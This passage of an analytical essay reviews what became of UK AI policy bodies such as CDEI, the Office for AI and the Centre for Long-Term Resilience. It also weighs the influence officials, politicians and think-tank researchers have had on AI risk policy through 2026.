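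Dowden attached a fuller response on bias, the UK government's *Appendix A* (2021). It lists related activity across government but does not accept or reject each recommendation. Some of this activity resulted directly from the review. For example, the education department had asked CDEI to write guidance for councils on using data analytics in children's social care. But the response does not address the recommendation that the Home Office define who is responsible for data analytics in policing, or the one about opening official statistics to more organisations that want to test for bias.

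The government did not accept the mandatory duty in Recommendation 16, but offered to develop and pilot transparency measures later in 2021. The Central Digital and Data Office, a Cabinet Office unit created after CDEI finished its review, was to lead this work with CDEI's support.

The result was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard form in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The government made it mandatory across central government in 2024, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Very few bodies had published anything before that, and 53 of the 59 records available in May 2025 had appeared in the previous twelve months. The total later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

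CDEI had wanted the duty to cover the whole public sector, but it still excludes police forces and councils, which belonged to two of the four sectors CDEI studied. In October 2025 the government was still working on a legal basis for the standard. The Government Digital Service's job advert *Data and AI Ethicist* (2025) lists this work among the tasks the successful applicant might take on.

Recommendation 10 was for guidance on what the Equality Act requires of organisations that use algorithms. In an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, a minister was later asked what the government had done to clarify this, and began by pointing out that the Act already prohibits discrimination that results from using an algorithm.

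CDEI seems to have had more effect with its review of online targeting. According to the UK government's *Appendix B* (2021), the government's online safety plans dealt with a significant number of the review's recommendations, such as giving a regulator oversight of the systems that recommend content. CDEI's staff had shared their evidence with the officials developing the policy. But the plans were already under way, so it is hard to tell how much CDEI changed, and both CDEI and the ministers responsible for it had reason to present its work as useful. The plans also left out paid advertising, a large part of the review.

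On 10 September 2021 the government gave up the idea of an independent adviser. In a statement in the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), John Whittingdale, the minister for data, said that CDEI's main role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy", meaning helping organisations to put it into practice. The government was not planning to give CDEI a basis in law "at this time", and CDEI would no longer report to Parliament separately from the digital department. Anyone who had joined in 2019 because CDEI might write or enforce the rules for AI now worked for a delivery team.

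### The Office for AI and the National AI Strategy

Twelve days after Whittingdale's statement, the government published the National AI Strategy, for which the Office for AI was responsible. The Office was now the more relevant of the two units for anybody interested in advanced AI, which would have been hard to predict from its beginnings.

The two parent departments had advertised for a deputy director to run the Office on a two-year contract at £65,000 to £80,000, according to UKAuthority's *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work*. The job went to Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist. Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018) reported that her task was to plan how to carry out each part of the Sector Deal and decide how to measure progress. In practice this meant improving the supply of people with AI skills,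 helping the industry grow and encouraging businesses to use AI.

The Office also provided staff support for the AI Council, which began work in 2019 with 21 members from business, universities and the public sector. Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the council, and Hall led its work on skills, according to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*. The council had no powers, and its role was to advise ministers, encourage companies to cooperate, and identify barriers to growth, according to a UK government press release.

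The council's most important advice was its AI Roadmap of January 2021, which the government had commissioned. The main recommendation of the 16 was that Britain should have a national AI strategy. The council also wanted the government to lead on standards for governing data and to make Britain a global leader in good AI governance, and ministers took up both recommendations in the strategy. The Roadmap got a quicker and fuller response than CDEI's review of bias, probably because the government was happy to do what the council recommended. A national strategy commits ministers to very little, whereas the transparency duty CDEI recommended would have bound every public body that used algorithms.

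The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Its three parts covered investment in research and skills, the use of AI throughout the economy, and governance. In the part on governance, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, and the unforeseeable changes this would mean for Britain and the world. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, and it is non-aligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended. Longtermists shared the government's concern, and people outside government later claimed some credit for the wording.

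The strategy also gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating an assessment of long-term AI safety and risks across government, including whether officials had enough technical expertise. Little came of this in public over the next year and a half. In 2018 the Office's mission was to encourage the responsible and innovative use of AI by working with organisations, promoting growth and making recommendations on data, skills and adoption. The brochure the Office published after the strategy describes its mission in almost exactly the same words.

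In March 2023 the government published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI. It did not propose a new regulator or, at first, a new law. Later that year ministers set up a taskforce, separate from the Office for AI, which was the first government team whose main job was extreme risk from AI. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute.

The advice on the Office for AI was probably good for newcomers, though for reasons its author did not foresee. A generalist who joined in 2019 could have worked on Britain's main AI policy document within two years and on the white paper within four. But the Office was small and can have had only a few openings a year. There is also no public record of what its staff went on to do, so it is plausible but unproven that a job there helped people into more influential AI posts.

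### The Treasury, the Cabinet Office and Number 10

The case for the central departments rested on their power and prestige. CDEI's history gives that case some support, because central officials settled questions that CDEI's staff could only raise. The Treasury announced CDEI in one Budget and commissioned its two big reviews in the next, and the Cabinet Office decided how far the government would go on transparency.

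The central departments had power over AI policy but did not necessarily offer jobs working on it. The account in Hilton's notes guessed that one Treasury official dealt with the funding for the new units, as a small part of a wider job and without much say. From 2023 to 2026 AI also had its own department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and most officials who wanted to work on AI full time would have had to leave the central departments. A posting to the Treasury or Number 10 made sense as preparation for a later AI job, which is all the account claimed.

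The author also suggested working on relations between the government's national security staff and the two AI units, who had hardly any contact with each other. An official who did this from either side, the author argued, would be well placed both to deal with AI risk and to build a career in AI policy. The suggestion was shrewd, since ministers eventually made security central to their work on advanced AI and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

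### The national risk register and other suggested homes

80,000 Hours had highlighted another part of the Cabinet Office, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which belonged to the National Security Secretariat of about 200 staff. The team maintained the national risk register, the government's public list of emergencies that could seriously affect Britain.

According to Hilton's notes, each department was responsible for particular risks, such as epidemics for the health department and civil nuclear accidents for the business department, and the Cabinet Office coordinated the departments. No department was obviously responsible for harm from advanced AI, which may help explain why Hilton had seen no AI risk in the Cabinet Office's analysis. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI endorsed evidence from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk about cyber-security and a possible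 AI arms race but, as Hilton noted, did not recognise risks from superintelligence.

AI first appeared as a risk in the August 2023 edition of the National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office classed it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually does damage, and did not give it the full assessment it gave to risks such as floods and pandemics. Its examples of the harm AI could do were the spread of disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

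Somebody who joined the secretariat in 2017 because of AI would therefore have spent about six years working mostly on other emergencies. They might have got AI onto the list sooner, which would have been a clear case of counterfactual impact. But the timing suggests that AI was added more because of public events than because of persuasion from within.

80,000 Hours also suggested the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Its staff produced a paper on the future risks of the most advanced AI systems before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That makes it one of the better suggestions in the 2017 list, although its role was to inform other departments, not to run policy.

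The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's think tank, was a more specialised choice because it worked only on defence. It studies how long-term trends might affect national security, and in 2018 it published a paper on how soldiers and machines might work together. It was one of the few places in government where staff routinely thought decades ahead.

### What became of the two units

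The Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) both moved to DSIT in early 2023. CDEI lost its advisory board that September, when the members' terms ended and the government did not renew them. CDEI published reflections on the board's work the same month in *Championing responsible innovation* (2023).

Early in 2024, the Office for AI became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate and CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The government said it would no longer keep a separate brand for the Office for AI because AI was now so central to the department's work. CDEI's staff were using their new name by March, when they launched updated guidance on the transparency standard (Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2024).

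The teams that developed the standard later moved to the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees the government's online services, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The October 2025 job advert gives an idea of what CDEI's old work had become. The Responsible Data and AI team wanted three permanent ethicists at Grade 7, with London salaries of £61,740 to £70,219, to run the transparency standard and a framework for the ethical use of data and AI. The posts dealt almost entirely with the government's own use of AI and, unlike most of the jobs open to graduates in 2019, called for experience in AI ethics or a related field.

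Nine months later, in July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT and divided its work among three departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, where CDEI began, and the transparency work presumably went with it.

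The successor to the Office for AI is the AI Taskforce, part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. It directs the government's AI strategy and puts it into practice, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, and the minister for AI attends Cabinet. The taskforce's stated aims are economic growth and better public services, much like those of the 2018 Sector Deal, but the same central team is now also responsible for the country's main body for testing advanced AI. Officials who chose the Cabinet Office in 2019 for its general usefulness and stayed would now, seven years later, be in the department that leads on AI.

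Heloise Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government. She pointed out that the AI minister now works across two departments and that neither contains the Government Digital Service or its team for building AI tools. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to modernise them when it was in the Cabinet Office.

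Two weeks after the announcement of DSIT's closure, MPs on the science and technology committee complained that it was unclear where the department's civil servants would go (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*). Their chair, Chi Onwurah, said this affected thousands of officials. AI assurance, the part of CDEI's work closest to AI safety, was also in doubt. That month BCS, the professional body for computing, launched a government-backed group to make AI auditing a recognised profession. According to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, it was still waiting to hear which department would be responsible for it.

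## How much one official can influence, and by what means

The argument for joining any of these teams was that ministers have time to decide only a small part of what a department does, and officials settle much of the rest. 80,000 Hours thought officials had the most freedom to shape policy when a minister wanted change but would not supervise it, or had a goal but no plan. Officials could also shape policy when a detail turned out to matter more than expected.

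Page and Jenkins, whose study the charity used, found examples among the officials they interviewed. Some were redesigning the grants that central government pays to local councils, knowing only that the new system should be "simpler and fairer". A simpler formula may well be less fair, so the officials had to work out how much of one aim to give up for the other. Another group was checking whether a bill gave a public body enough power to do its job, and realised that their worry, if correct, affected the wording of a great many other laws.

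The charity's most striking example came from its interview with a Treasury official. While reviewing a department's spending, she determined how £250 million was spent in her policy area, because ministers were examining only larger sums. She did it by persuading senior officials, who could have refused. This is her own account, and the charity did not report where the money would have gone without her. Still, £250 million is about 0.03% of annual government spending, so it is easy to believe that ministers left the decision to others.

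A British official with decades of experience in several departments gave much higher estimates in a Forum post, *a flaw in the influence policymakers to make an impact*. The official estimated that ministers agree with their officials' recommendations at least 95% of the time, and that officials take 90% of the practical decisions but keep things as they are in 90% of those. If that is right, officials change something in only about 9% of practical decisions.

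The 95% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same official explains that civil servants always try to match their recommendations to the government's agenda and the minister's wishes. A minister who agrees with nearly everything may be following the officials' advice, or the officials may have learned what the minister will accept. To tell which, someone would have to count the cases where the minister and officials wanted different things, which nobody seems to have done.

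### The budget per official

To illustrate the scale of the opportunity, 80,000 Hours divided the £802 billion that the government expected to spend in 2017–18 by the number of officials at or above various grades. It then guessed, from "rough impressions", that a talented official could improve how well budgets are spent by 1% to 10%. The last column applies that guess to each row.

| Officials counted | Number | Budget per official | Value of a 1–10% improvement |
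|---|---|---|---|
| All | 419,400 | £1.9 million | £19,000–£190,000 |
| HEO and above | 145,320 | £5.5 million | £55,000–£550,000 |
| Senior civil service | 5,100 | £157 million | £1.6 million–£15.7 million |

The charity concluded that such a person might have an impact worth hundreds of thousands of pounds a year. This was a cautious reading of its table, at the upper end of the first two rows and far below the third. But the method has problems that caution doesn't fix.

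Each row divides the same £802 billion, so the rows can't be added together. Some of the £157 million attributed to a senior official is also attributed to the HEOs who work for them, and it could also be attributed in part to the Treasury officials who approve the spending. If everybody at HEO or above improved their share by 10%, the total gain would be £80 billion, including the senior officials' contribution. In practice, a dozen people might work on one submission, and each could honestly tell an interviewer that they had improved it.

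The result also depends heavily on who is counted. Many senior officials run prisons, computer systems or finance teams. According to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), only 26% of the senior civil service belongs to the policy profession. If the same was true in 2017, about 1,300 of the 5,100 senior officials worked on policy, and dividing the budget among them alone would raise the figure to about £600 million each, though nobody would have gained influence. The senior civil service has also grown by 52% since 2010, partly because departments have used promotions to make up for poor pay, so the budget per senior official can fall without anybody losing influence.

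Officials have no discretion over much of the £802 billion, such as state pensions, benefits and interest on the national debt. They pay pensions to the people who qualify, at the rate the law sets, so an unusually talented official in the pensions department pays out the same amount as an ordinary one.

The calculation makes more sense for foreign aid. The charity repeated it for the Department for International Development, which spent £10 billion a year and had about 90 senior officials, or £111 million per official. Aid officials could choose between projects, and some projects save many more lives per pound than others. An official who moved £1 million from a less effective project to a more effective one would have had a measurable effect.

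AI policy is very different, because most of it concerns rules. CDEI's budget for 2021–22 came to less than £100,000 per member of staff, so a 10% improvement in how it was spent would be worth less than £10,000 a year per person. Yet CDEI's work led to the mandatory transparency standard. For the Office for AI, the same calculation gives an absurdly high figure. Dividing the £1 billion Sector Deal among its ten or so staff gives £100 million each, but they controlled hardly any of that money.

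80,000 Hours made a better argument in the same passage. It compared government decisions to a negotiation in which one official rarely changes the outcome but occasionally does, with large effects, much as one vote occasionally decides an election. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but people can estimate how often a single vote is decisive from past election results, and no such records exist for submissions to ministers. Many of the officials the charity spoke to did not feel they had much influence. The charity explained this by saying that many jobs offer little opportunity and that impact is hard to see even in the good ones. That may be true, but officials who had no influence would have given the same answer.

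### Does concern for the long term give an official an "edge"?

80,000 Hours made counterfactual impact a condition of its advice. It wanted recruits to have an "edge" over the typical official, and warned that people who use their position badly can make matters worse, particularly on pandemics or nuclear weapons. The condition is quite demanding, because the Fast Stream turned away about 39,000 people for 2017, and the best people it rejected were probably nearly as good as the weakest it accepted.

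Some of the advantages the charity suggested are ordinary skills. It thought officials often knew too little economics and statistics, did not look hard for evidence against their own proposals, and did not test their plans properly before carrying them out. A recruit could learn to run a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its policy has failed and tries to explain why. Such skills are useful whatever the minister wants, and officials keep them when they change jobs.

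The charity also listed paying more attention to the long-term future as an edge, on the grounds that policymakers neglect people without political power. This edge is different because it concerns the government's goals, which ministers decide. An official can tell a minister that a policy ignores a risk twenty years away, but the minister can reply that the budget is for this year, and the official then has to carry out the minister's decision.

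Concern for the long term therefore helps when it leads to something a minister can use, such as an early warning or a cheap precaution. The National AI Strategy's passage on non-aligned artificial general intelligence is probably the best British example from before 2022. Somebody had to think of including it, but it cost almost nothing and did not conflict with the government's plans for growth.

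Knowledge is a stronger basis for an advantage over colleagues than concern or the unusual beliefs about timing that D_M_x had in mind. In 2019 an official who had followed research on AI safety would have known arguments that few colleagues had met. This would have helped on a team writing AI policy but hardly at all on a team writing rail policy. But somebody who joined the government because of a belief about AI would find it unusually hard to look for evidence against that belief, which is the failing that 80,000 Hours criticised in other officials.

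### Staying long enough to use it

An official's special knowledge of AI matters only while they stay in an AI job, and the civil service gives people strong reasons to leave. The Institute for Government's *Moving on*, published in January 2019, found that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office each lost a quarter of their staff every year. The Treasury's welfare policy team and the housing ministry's homelessness team changed almost entirely in three years. At a loss of a quarter a year, about four in ten members would remain after three years, so these two teams must have been losing people much faster.

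The Institute estimated that this turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, and thought the indirect costs were higher. It has since corrected its claim that senior officials stay in post for less than two years on average. The figure was the average time they had been in post so far, so their full stays would be longer.

Pay explains much of the movement between jobs. Before 2010 most officials got a rise every year, according to the Institute for Government's *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover*. Since then they have generally had to change jobs to earn more. Managers have few ways to persuade good people to stay. An official who spent six years on AI would probably earn less than colleagues who moved around.

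Staff turnover was a serious problem in the departments that mattered for AI. In 2021–22, 13.6% of all officials left the civil service or changed departments, but the rate was above 15% in both the digital and business departments, which jointly oversaw the Office for AI. The Cabinet Office lost more than a quarter of its staff. These figures, from the Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service*, leave out moves within a department. The Institute believes such moves are far more common, but the government publishes no data on them.

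The share of officials leaving government or changing departments fell from 12.7% in 2023–24 to 8.9% in 2024–25, mainly because fewer people changed departments. In 2023–24, 7.5% left government altogether, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*, and roughly another 5% changed departments, a record. The Institute for Government suspects that recruitment freezes caused the fall and warns ministers against thinking they have solved the problem. Governments have worried about turnover since at least the Fulton report of 1968. Adverts for senior jobs now state how long the successful candidate should expect to stay, but this isn't a contractual requirement.

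The shortage of specialists is partly an advantage for newcomers, because someone who stayed on an AI team for three or four years could easily know more about the subject than everyone else there, including the director.

But the people that official has persuaded will also leave, and their successors may not know why a particular sentence in a strategy mattered. Influence probably lasts longest when it is written into a law, a published standard or a job description. CDEI's transparency standard has outlasted CDEI, whereas no comparable standard supported the National AI Strategy's promise to assess long-term AI risks.

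### What the rules allow

The Civil Service Code requires integrity, honesty and objectivity as well as political neutrality. Officials must base their advice to ministers on evidence and include facts the ministers would rather not hear.

Suppose an official is working on a bill to speed up the use of AI in hospitals and thinks it should require safety tests. The official can set out the evidence in a submission, list tests as an option and recommend them. If the minister says no, the official has to help draft the bill without the tests. 80,000 Hours suggested that people in this position could try to make a policy less bad, or avoid jobs in areas where they disagree with the government's aims. The official can also resign, but may not leak the submission, brief a friendly MP or work slowly in the hope that the bill runs out of time.

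The charity considered whether deceiving a minister might sometimes produce a better outcome, and told readers not to do it, arguing that the system can only do good if ministers can trust their officials. The warning matters especially for readers who judge actions by their outcomes, since someone who believes the future of humanity is at stake could talk themselves into an exception. The Code requires honesty whatever the outcome.

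Officials can also bias a minister's views without lying, which is a harder problem. As *a flaw in the influence policymakers to make an impact* points out, officials write ministers' speeches and recommend whom they should meet and which risks they should hear about. An official worried about AI could fill a meeting with experts who share the worry, and everything they said might be true. This would breach objectivity, but a busy minister would be unlikely to notice. 80,000 Hours did not discuss the problem, and critics later raised a version of it about the network as a whole.

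### Private offices, useful colleagues and HIPE

Most of 80,000 Hours' sources recommended working in a minister's private office to get ahead. Private secretaries see how the department works at the top. Rhodes, who had watched them at work, reported that they all spoke of the "incredible network" they acquired. The post offers more access than influence, since private secretaries mostly pass on advice that other people have written. Its main value comes later, when they can use the contacts they have made.

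The charity advised officials to move between teams while building up experience in a broad area such as science policy or national security. It also told them to take the initiative, for example by covering for absent colleagues, starting projects, or joining teams with too much work, where junior staff often get more responsibility. Before accepting a job, they should ask somebody who knew the team how much the minister interfered. The ideal minister took enough interest to get things done without micromanaging.

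Officials were also supposed to ask whether a team had any practical way to change things. The Treasury can alter a tax in the Budget, for example, while the health department has to work through bodies such as NHS England. Neither of the AI units had legal powers, so both would have done badly on this test.

The charity also recommended talking to academics, think tanks, people affected by a policy, and other members of the effective altruism movement. The long-serving official on the Forum explained that an official can use such contacts to commission research that the government then publishes, which makes the findings easier for colleagues to accept, or can introduce ministers to campaigners they will come to trust. The official also advised proposing small, reasonable steps and letting colleagues take the credit. A commenter who had worked for Singapore's government was less hopeful,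 and said that colleagues greet a new idea with a "dead-eye stare" because it means more work.

Officials who wanted help with this could turn to the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), a network that civil servants founded in 2017. One of its founders, Sophie Dannreuther, worked in seven government departments before becoming director of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. She also co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks, with Ord, Mercer and others. Her career was a good example of the movement between teams that the charity recommended, though she later left government.

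HIPE later became Impactful Government Careers. It runs workshops and events, does research and coaches officials individually, according to the EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers*. The coaching addressed the difficulty of judging from an advert how much influence a job will bring, when most adverts are open for only about two weeks.

Its advice on changing an organisation from the inside, which Hilton posted to the Forum in November 2022, was modest. New officials should spend about six months finding out why things are as they are before trying to change them. They should suggest a process for looking into a problem instead of arriving with a solution, and expect large changes to need pressure from politicians or the public. One of its success stories was a civil servant who noticed that new staff got lost in an open-plan office and put numbers on the desks.

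It is difficult to say how much HIPE achieved. An official who found a better job after coaching might have found it anyway, and for a year and a half the organisation had only one full-time employee and some volunteers. It probably helped most by passing on inside knowledge about teams and ministers, which 80,000 Hours could not keep up to date from its few interviews.

### Civil service or party politics?

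Hilton preferred politics mainly because politicians make the final decisions. He said most people he knew would agree that more effective altruists should move towards politics, but acknowledged that others in the movement disagreed because politicians hold power only briefly.

He was comparing only people who do well in politics with people who do well in the civil service. He guessed that an entry-level civil service job had slightly more impact than working as an MP's researcher, but that the particular job and MP mattered more. He stressed that this was a gut feeling, and he thought what counted was the job a person would have later in their career.

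The long-serving official on the Forum argued that MPs don't write laws and that civil servants do most of the real work. This seems to contradict Hilton, but the argument was aimed mainly at people hoping to influence politicians through campaigning and has little bearing on becoming a minister. The commenter from Singapore gave Hilton some support, saying that officials defer to elected politicians in a way they never do to their own colleagues.

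So the dispute depends on the odds of success. If a minister responsible for AI has ten times the influence of a senior official, politics is the better bet only for somebody whose chance of becoming that minister is more than a tenth of their chance of reaching the senior civil service. There are only about a hundred ministers at once, and one or two of them deal with AI. Time in office also favours the official, who may have ten or twenty years, while a reshuffle can move a minister at any moment. Neither Hilton nor his critics give figures for any of this.

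Hilton counted perhaps 40 effective altruists in the civil service and none in politics. This shows that politics was neglected, and one of Hilton's readers suggested that an early entrant could have told others what the work was like. But the count is also less helpful than it looks, because it may show that the movement's members were poorly suited to politics. 80,000 Hours recommended a political career to people with strong social skills who were happy to commit to one party, and many people drawn to a movement that prizes impartial comparison would not enjoy defending a party line on television.

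Recruits could not easily postpone choosing between the civil service and politics, because fast streamers and senior officials are not allowed to take part in national politics. They could not, for example, campaign for a parliamentary seat at weekends. Hilton thought it was easier to move in and out of the civil service than politics, and expected senior politicians to struggle to become senior officials. This favoured starting in the civil service for graduates who were unsure, since a few years there would at least show them what ministers do.

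## Advising from outside: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and its peers

People who did not want to join the civil service or enter party politics could try to advise the government from outside. A think-tank researcher can work on AI for ten years without having to change jobs for a pay rise, can criticise ministers in public, and never has to carry out a policy they oppose. But researchers see a draft strategy only if somebody shows it to them, and officials write the papers that reach the minister.

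In Britain the obvious employer was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank that Todd recommended in 2021.

### Who founded it, and when

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who had both worked at the Department for International Development, set up CLTR under the name Alpenglow. Mercer, who trained as a lawyer, had been the department's head of external affairs and had advised and written speeches in the Secretary of State's office, according to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He had earlier helped to run a public affairs consultancy in London. Dannreuther had been a policy and partnerships officer at the department and, according to CSER, a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office.

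They knew how a department works and what a minister has time to read, but neither was an AI specialist, and they relied on academics for expertise on the risks.

Sources disagree about whether CLTR was founded in 2019 or 2020. The official register entry, Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED*, lists Mercer as a director from 11 November 2019. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial page built on register data, gives the same day for the company's incorporation. The first outside directors joined in February and March 2020, and Dannreuther joined the board that December. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's undated *About* page puts its beginnings only "five years ago".

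The founders registered the company in 2019, before Covid-19 was known, and 2020 is a reasonable date for the start of its work. The pandemic soon gave them their best argument for preparing for rare disasters. They had adopted the name Centre for Long-Term Resilience by June 2021, though the company's legal name is still Alpenglow.

CLTR's early board had close ties to the people recommending it, so the recommendation was not disinterested, though it may well have been right. Niel Bowerman, a director from February 2020 to February 2024, had written 80,000 Hours' 2019 article on careers in American AI policy and was on CLTR's board when Todd recommended it on behalf of 80,000 Hours. The other two early directors were Jade Leung, who worked on AI governance, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

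### From a research paper to a minister's desk

CLTR's founders thought that ministers and officials spent so much time on urgent problems that they neglected important ones that could wait. Academics in Oxford and Cambridge had studied some of these problems for years, but wrote mostly for one another. CLTR turned their work into proposals a department could adopt, such as one for a "compute fund".

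The proposal began when researchers noticed that much AI progress depended on very large amounts of computing power, or compute, which universities and charities could not afford. People who wanted to study the safety of advanced systems therefore struggled to run the necessary experiments.

CLTR and its academic partners turned this into a request for a pool of suitable computers that researchers working on safety or socially useful applications could use for free. They estimated it would cost about £35 million a year. They also pointed out that the US Congress had asked a task force to look into a similar scheme, so a British official could show that a serious government was already considering the idea.

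They timed the request for the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Officials preparing bids for the review need costed proposals, and at other times they can do little with an idea even if they like it.

CLTR offered officials meetings with experts and workshops on particular policies. Its staff also gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy and wrote articles for the *Financial Times* and *Times Red Box*, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, an evaluation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors.

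CLTR also aimed to keep helping the government after the briefing, which it calls giving the government "extra hands". Its staff comment on draft policies and put officials in touch with specialists. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* also lists helping experts take up placements in government.

Outside advice is useful to an official who has two weeks to write a submission and no time to read the literature. But an official who relies on it because they lack expertise may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

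The method also favours small requests. CLTR asked for steps the government could take within a year, mostly by spending modest sums or changing its own behaviour. None of its 2021 AI proposals would have put a legal duty on the companies developing the most advanced systems.

### *Future Proof* and its AI proposals

CLTR published its first major publication, *Future Proof*, on 2 June 2021. *Future Proof* had eleven authors, led by CLTR's two founders and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The others included two of the early directors and Sam Hilton.

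They rated the government's attention to each risk green, amber or red. They gave AI amber, because it received some attention but not enough, and biosecurity amber to red. They praised ministers for setting up the Office for AI and CDEI, but thought the government was spending very little on the full range of risks that worried AI safety researchers.

The AI chapter covered AI misuse, accidents, and slower changes to society such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies and states. It also warned that human-level AI would be an extreme risk if it did not share human objectives and values.

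The government has no duty to reply to a think tank's report, unlike a report from a parliamentary committee, so finding out what happened to these proposals means looking at later policy. The table includes proposals about AI from the chapters on risk management and research. The costs are annual estimates by Ord and colleagues.

| Proposal | Body that would act | Cost | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
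| Track progress in AI | CDEI, the Alan Turing Institute or a new body | £600,000 | Largely met, by a different body |
| Bring technical experts into government | Parliament and several departments | £1.5 million | Partly met, through other schemes |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | Ministry of Defence | None given | Weaker promise in 2022 |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their lives | Mainly defence bodies | £200,000 | Partly met by defence rules in 2024 |
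| Change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Ministry of Defence | None given | Not adopted |
| Create a compute fund | None named | £35 million | Met on a larger scale from 2023 |
| Fund more research on AI safety | Turing Institute, the new research agency ARIA or a hub at Southampton | None given | Met, partly through ARIA |
| Create a safety regulator for defence software | Defence Safety Authority | £5 million | Not created |

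Of CLTR's proposals, the compute fund has the best record. In 2023 the government announced the AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for researchers, and by that November it had promised £300 million, more than eight years' spending at the rate CLTR proposed. But in March that year, soon after ChatGPT made AI a political priority, an independent review commissioned by ministers had recommended more computing power. CLTR proposed the idea early, but by 2023 the government had other reasons to act.

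The government also did most of what CLTR wanted on tracking AI. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 promised closer monitoring of progress, and the AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since 2023. CLTR had suggested that CDEI could do this work, but the government did not give it the job, and ministers turned CDEI into a delivery team three months after *Future Proof* appeared.

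CLTR's proposals for improving technical expertise drew on TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists in congressional offices. It wanted British experts in both Parliament and the civil service, a fund to pay their salaries, and machine learning training for existing officials, similar to the Treasury's economics scholarships. Britain has since recruited specialists through the DSIT Fellowship and the AI Security Institute. These meet part of the need in government but do little for MPs, who have to question ministers about AI.

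The proposals for the armed forces had less success. Ord and colleagues feared that automation would make an accidental nuclear launch more likely, so they wanted Britain to promise never to put AI into the systems it uses to command and communicate with its nuclear forces, and to persuade other countries to do the same. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. Under that promise humans still decide whether to launch, but AI could be used in the systems that warn of an attack, where a false alarm might begin.

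Changing the definition of autonomous weapons, as the report requested, would have cost the government almost no money. The ministry's definition covered only machines that could understand "higher-level intent", which Ord and colleagues thought required almost human-level intelligence. No weapon in development would have met it, so British diplomats could discuss a ban on autonomous weapons without addressing any real weapon. In 2023 a House of Lords committee also asked for a workable definition, and the government declined to adopt one.

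Ord and colleagues also proposed regulating military AI through a new safety authority and a Joint Service Publication, the Ministry of Defence's usual form for internal rules. The ministry issued such a publication on dependable AI in November 2024 but did not create the authority.

These results suggest that cost was not the main obstacle. The annual costs in *Future Proof*, including those for biosecurity, total about £53 million, two-thirds of it for the compute fund. The government went furthest on that fund, but refused or weakened two proposals that would have limited what its armed forces could do. Similarly, ministers welcomed CDEI's work on transparency but were slow to bind public bodies to it.

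### The plan for a chief risk officer

Hilton wrote the chapter on how the government manages risk. Its main proposal was to adopt the "three lines of defence" that large companies use, which might have helped with AI, for which no department was clearly responsible. Units of two to six officials would manage particular risks within departments. A chief risk officer at the centre of government would assign risks to ministers and check their plans, and an independent National Extreme Risks Institute would look for mistakes in the whole system. Ord and colleagues put the cost at £8.3 million a year.

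The latest National Risk Register was evidence that the existing system could fail badly. It had suggested that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people in Britain.

Ministers were receptive to the general idea. Penny Mordaunt's *Paymaster General speech on National Resilience Strategy* (July 2021) described resilience as a priority for the prime minister. That week, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, by Ord and Dannreuther, welcomed her remarks and pressed for extreme risks to be a central part of both that strategy and the coming AI strategy.

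The plan gained some support in Parliament in December 2021, when *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report, recommended a government chief risk officer. The committee's members included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, who had both endorsed *Future Proof*. The committee had begun work before *Future Proof* appeared, so CLTR did not put the subject on its agenda. CLTR may have persuaded these influential people, or it may only have found people who already agreed.

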